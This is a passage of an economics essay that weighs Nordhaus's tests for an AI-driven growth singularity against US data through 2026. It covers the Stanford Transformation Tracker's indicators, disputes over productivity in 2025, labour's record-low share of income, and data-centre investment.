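Suppose h is 10% and labour earns 20% of income, leaving 80% for capital. If information capital earns 5% of income and buildings and other assets earn the other 75%, growth is 2.5% a year. If information capital earns all 80%, growth is 40% a year, though the simulation shows only 20% at that point because investment has not caught up. So if the rise came from housing, capital's share could reach 80% in 2100, as Nordhaus projected, without a singularity.

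The calculation should start from information capital's share of national income, which lengthens the wait. Information capital made up about a tenth of US private fixed assets in 2012. If it earned the same return as other assets, it would receive only about 4% of national income. It has to earn a higher return because it wears out faster, so its share should be larger, but 10% is a generous guess. With σ at 2 and a starting share of 10% instead of 40%, effective information capital must grow about 1,300-fold relative to other inputs, instead of 36-fold. If its quality improved by 10% a year and its quantity only kept pace with other inputs, that would take 75 years instead of 38.

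But the 80% figure depends on h. If research feedback made all capital improve by 30% a year, growth would reach 20% a year with capital's share still at 40%. The tests based on income shares would then miss the singularity, but the productivity test would detect it because total factor productivity would be growing 12% a year.

Robin Hanson took a more favourable view of the paper in 2015. In *Failed Singularity Model* he granted that many other economic models of a singularity are possible, but wrote that this one "sets a good standard for future efforts" and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model that fits the data better. Trammell and Korinek's robot economy is a candidate, since it allows steady growth and a constant capital share right up to the threshold. However, it would fit such data equally well whether the first robots were five years away or two hundred, whereas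 Nordhaus's model predicts what should change beforehand and so can be tested against data.

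## What the indicators show on data up to 2026

Nordhaus's tests can give an early warning only if someone keeps repeating them. His own data end between 2012 and 2015. The main effort to continue the work is the Transformation Tracker, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Connacher Murphy and Philip Trammell run at Stanford University. It is one of a set of AI indicators that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched in June, when the tracker was still called the Takeoff Tracker.

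### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab keeps three of the six indicators in Nordhaus's published article: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and the capital-output ratio because a singularity could raise or lower it. It also leaves out productivity growth that official statistics miss, because regular estimates are hard to find, but plans to add estimates from its own research. In the 2017 draft, the elasticity test was ambiguous and the other two omitted tests were negative. Even if each exclusion is justified, the selection favours the tests that Nordhaus had marked positive.

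The lab splits information capital into three series and productivity into two. It adds output growth, the real interest rate, energy use, electricity generation and two versions of a "network-adjusted" capital share. This share is the fraction of a product's price that owners of capital receive once every payment is traced down the supply chain. A carmaker, for example, divides its revenue among workers, owners and suppliers, and the suppliers divide theirs in the same way. If the share reached 100% in electronics, machines could make more machines without human labour, which is the feedback that drives Nordhaus's model.

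To score an indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data from about 1997 to 2019 and estimates how far and how long the series tends to stray from it. It then simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019, centred on the trend's 2010 value, as if the trend had gone flat that year. The lab compares the latest one-year average of the real data with the simulated values. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one from the 80th to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

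The reading of 1 July 2026 has two strong indicators, four mild and six neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

| Indicator | Score | State of the series |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Still on its old upward trend |
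| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Strong | Still on its old upward trend |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back at its level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively outside its past range |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above average |
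| Energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any industry | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |

The scores depend heavily on the choice of 2010 as the baseline. Suppose a share rose 0.3 percentage points a year from 1997 to 2019, with a standard deviation of two points around its trend, and then kept rising at the same rate. By 2026 it would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level and would score as strong evidence, although its trend had not changed since 1997. If it had stopped rising in 2019, it would still score as mild evidence. Both strong indicators follow trends that began long before modern AI.

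The lab does this on purpose because it regards a trend's persistence as evidence in itself. This approach fits Nordhaus's model, in which capital's share rises slowly for decades before growth accelerates. But it means that a strong score does not indicate that AI is the cause.

If no indicator had really changed since 2010, chance would put about 2.4 of the twelve at mild or above and about 2.4 at contradictory. In fact, six are at mild or above and none are at contradictory. This excess is weaker evidence than six independent indicators would provide, because three of the six concern information capital and tend to rise together. Scores can also change on small movements in the data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June version scored the interest rate neutral, and the July version scored it mild with the same description of the data.

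### Productivity growth and the dispute over 2025

Output per hour in US non-farm business rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The preliminary figure for the third quarter alone was an annual rate of 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). The government then raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter by 0.9 percentage points (Chinn, *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, 2026), to an annual rate of 4.3% (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). If the estimate of hours worked is unchanged, productivity growth in that quarter was closer to 5%. A single quarter is weak evidence, however, because the rate fluctuates widely. It was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8% two quarters later.

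Longer averages are more useful. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity grew 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.1% since 1947. Productivity growth has returned to its post-war average after a poor decade, but a singularity in Nordhaus's model would require it to keep rising.

Output per hour can also grow faster than TFP, the measure Nordhaus used, because it rises whenever firms give each worker more equipment. The difference matters during an investment boom. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (February 2026) cites research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that put underlying productivity gains close to zero after removing the effect of such investment.

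Earlier that month, Brynjolfsson had argued that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while fourth-quarter GDP still seemed to be growing at 3.7% a year, so output was rising with hardly any extra workers. Brynjolfsson thinks that a new technology first absorbs heavy investment and yields little, and that the United States was now entering the later "harvest phase". He added that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

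The Economist put the 2025 figure at about 1.9%. By then the first official estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. Output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, so the gap in 2025 was not unusual. Tighter immigration policy and a fall in temporary work had removed many people from low-productivity jobs, which raises average productivity without making any worker more productive.

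The Economist estimated AI's contribution to productivity growth by multiplying the increase in the share of work hours involving generative AI by the productivity gain in those hours. The share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, and field studies find gains of 15–30%. At those gains, the increase of 1.6 percentage points adds roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points to productivity growth. The Economist considered even this too generous, since it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. The method can also understate AI's contribution because it counts the hours people spend using AI, so an AI agent that works unattended for a day adds almost nothing to the estimate.

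The official figure for business productivity growth in 2025 is now 2.2%, closer to The Economist's estimate than to Brynjolfsson's. It rose partly because in March the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its count of hours worked for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. The figure for 2024 is 3.0%, so productivity growth slowed in 2025, the year that Brynjolfsson singled out.

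The strongest signs of AI's effects come from the industries closest to it. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in information and communications technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. But Nordhaus looked for an acceleration outside the computer industry, and manufacturing as a whole shows little, with output per hour growing only 0.5% a year since 2019. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) saw an emerging structural shift in successive quarters of rising output and nearly flat hours, but named AI as only one possible cause. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, credits a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending.

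### Labour's share and real wages

Labour's share of non-farm business output was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. For the whole economy, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The other 50.4% includes taxes on production and the earnings of the self-employed as well as capital income.

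Nordhaus's faster trend, 0.47 points a year, implies that capital's share should have gained about five points since 2015. Indexes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics allow a comparison from 2017. Labour's share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that unit. From 2017 to the second quarter of 2026, unit labour cost in the business sector rose 24.0% and the price rose 32.5%:

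1.240 / 1.325 = 0.936

Labour's share of output fell from about 56.4% to 52.8%. This drop of 3.6 points, or 0.4 points a year, is slightly slower than Nordhaus's trend. The rate is nearly the same when measured from early 2000. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives a share of 63.9% for that date, though the figure comes from an older edition of the data.

However, nearly half of the fall since 2017 is very recent. The same calculation gives an average share of 54.5% for 2025, so the share fell by only a quarter of a point a year from 2017 to 2025, about half of Nordhaus's rate. In the second quarter of 2026, business prices rose at an annual rate of 7.4% while hourly pay rose 2.4%. Roytburg describes oil-driven inflation in the spring and summer. Such a shock moves income from workers to owners without any new machines, and the shift may reverse when wages catch up.

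The choice of end date changes the forecast by about sixty years. Capital's share of business output would reach the simulation's 80% around 2107, close to Nordhaus's date, if it kept rising at its pace from 2017 to mid-2026, but only after 2160 at its pace from 2017 to 2025.

Wages have not accelerated. Real hourly pay in the business sector rose 9.5% from 2017 to the second quarter of 2026, or about 1.0% a year, close to the 1.1% Nordhaus found for 2000 to 2013. In non-farm business, real hourly pay fell 0.1% over the latest year.

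### Other reasons for capital's rising share

Housing may explain part of the rise in capital's share that Nordhaus found, but not much of the recent rise. Labour's share still falls in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data for the business sector, which exclude owner-occupied homes.

Measurement problems may explain some of the fall in labour's published share. The bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees. If they earn more, labour's true share is higher than the published one, but this error produces a falling trend only if it grows over time. Depreciation may matter more, because it grows as firms shift from buildings to servers and software that last a few years. Capital's measured share includes depreciation, so it rises even if the owners of capital are no better off.

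Growing market power would also make α, the weight on capital in Nordhaus's model, appear to rise. A firm with weak competitors can charge more above its costs, and the extra profit counts as capital income. Daco points to record profit margins, at 14.9% of GDP, and to gains concentrated in a limited number of firms. An increase of only about 7% in prices relative to costs would account for the whole fall in labour's share since 2017. Profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 17.8% in the year to mid-2026, which either market power or the jump in oil prices could explain.

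Machines may also be replacing workers. In Nordhaus's model, hourly pay (adjusted for the prices that firms charge) grows 1/σ times as fast as output per hour. From 2017 to 2025, pay measured this way rose 14.0% and output per hour rose 18.1%, which implies a σ of about 1.3. Extending the period to mid-2026 raises the estimate to about 1.6. Half a year of high inflation is very unlikely to have made machines that much better at replacing workers, so the estimate must reflect something besides substitution.

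The network-adjusted share for electronics is a more direct check, because it should rise if machines are taking over the production of machines. It is flat or slightly falling. Trammell wrote in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June version that the macroeconomic data still contained little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

### Information capital and data centres

Information capital's share of the capital stock has risen since Nordhaus's data ended. Software and R&D have kept growing as a share of business assets, as they did before the AI boom. Data-centre construction does not explain this growth and may even hold their share down, because the buildings add to total business assets but are not software or research.

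Information-processing equipment's share of business equipment fell after the early 2000s and has only recently recovered. Data centres probably account for most of the recovery, though official asset classes do not separate their servers from other computers. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers, the trade category that includes AI servers, rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026. The increase equals about 1.2% of GDP. But the equipment share was just as high after the dot-com boom, which did not lead to a singularity.

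Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated that data centres and related investment supplied roughly 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. His figure is too high if it includes imported servers without subtracting the imports, because buying an imported server raises investment and imports by the same amount and so adds nothing to GDP. The server enters the capital stock at once but raises output only when someone uses it productively.
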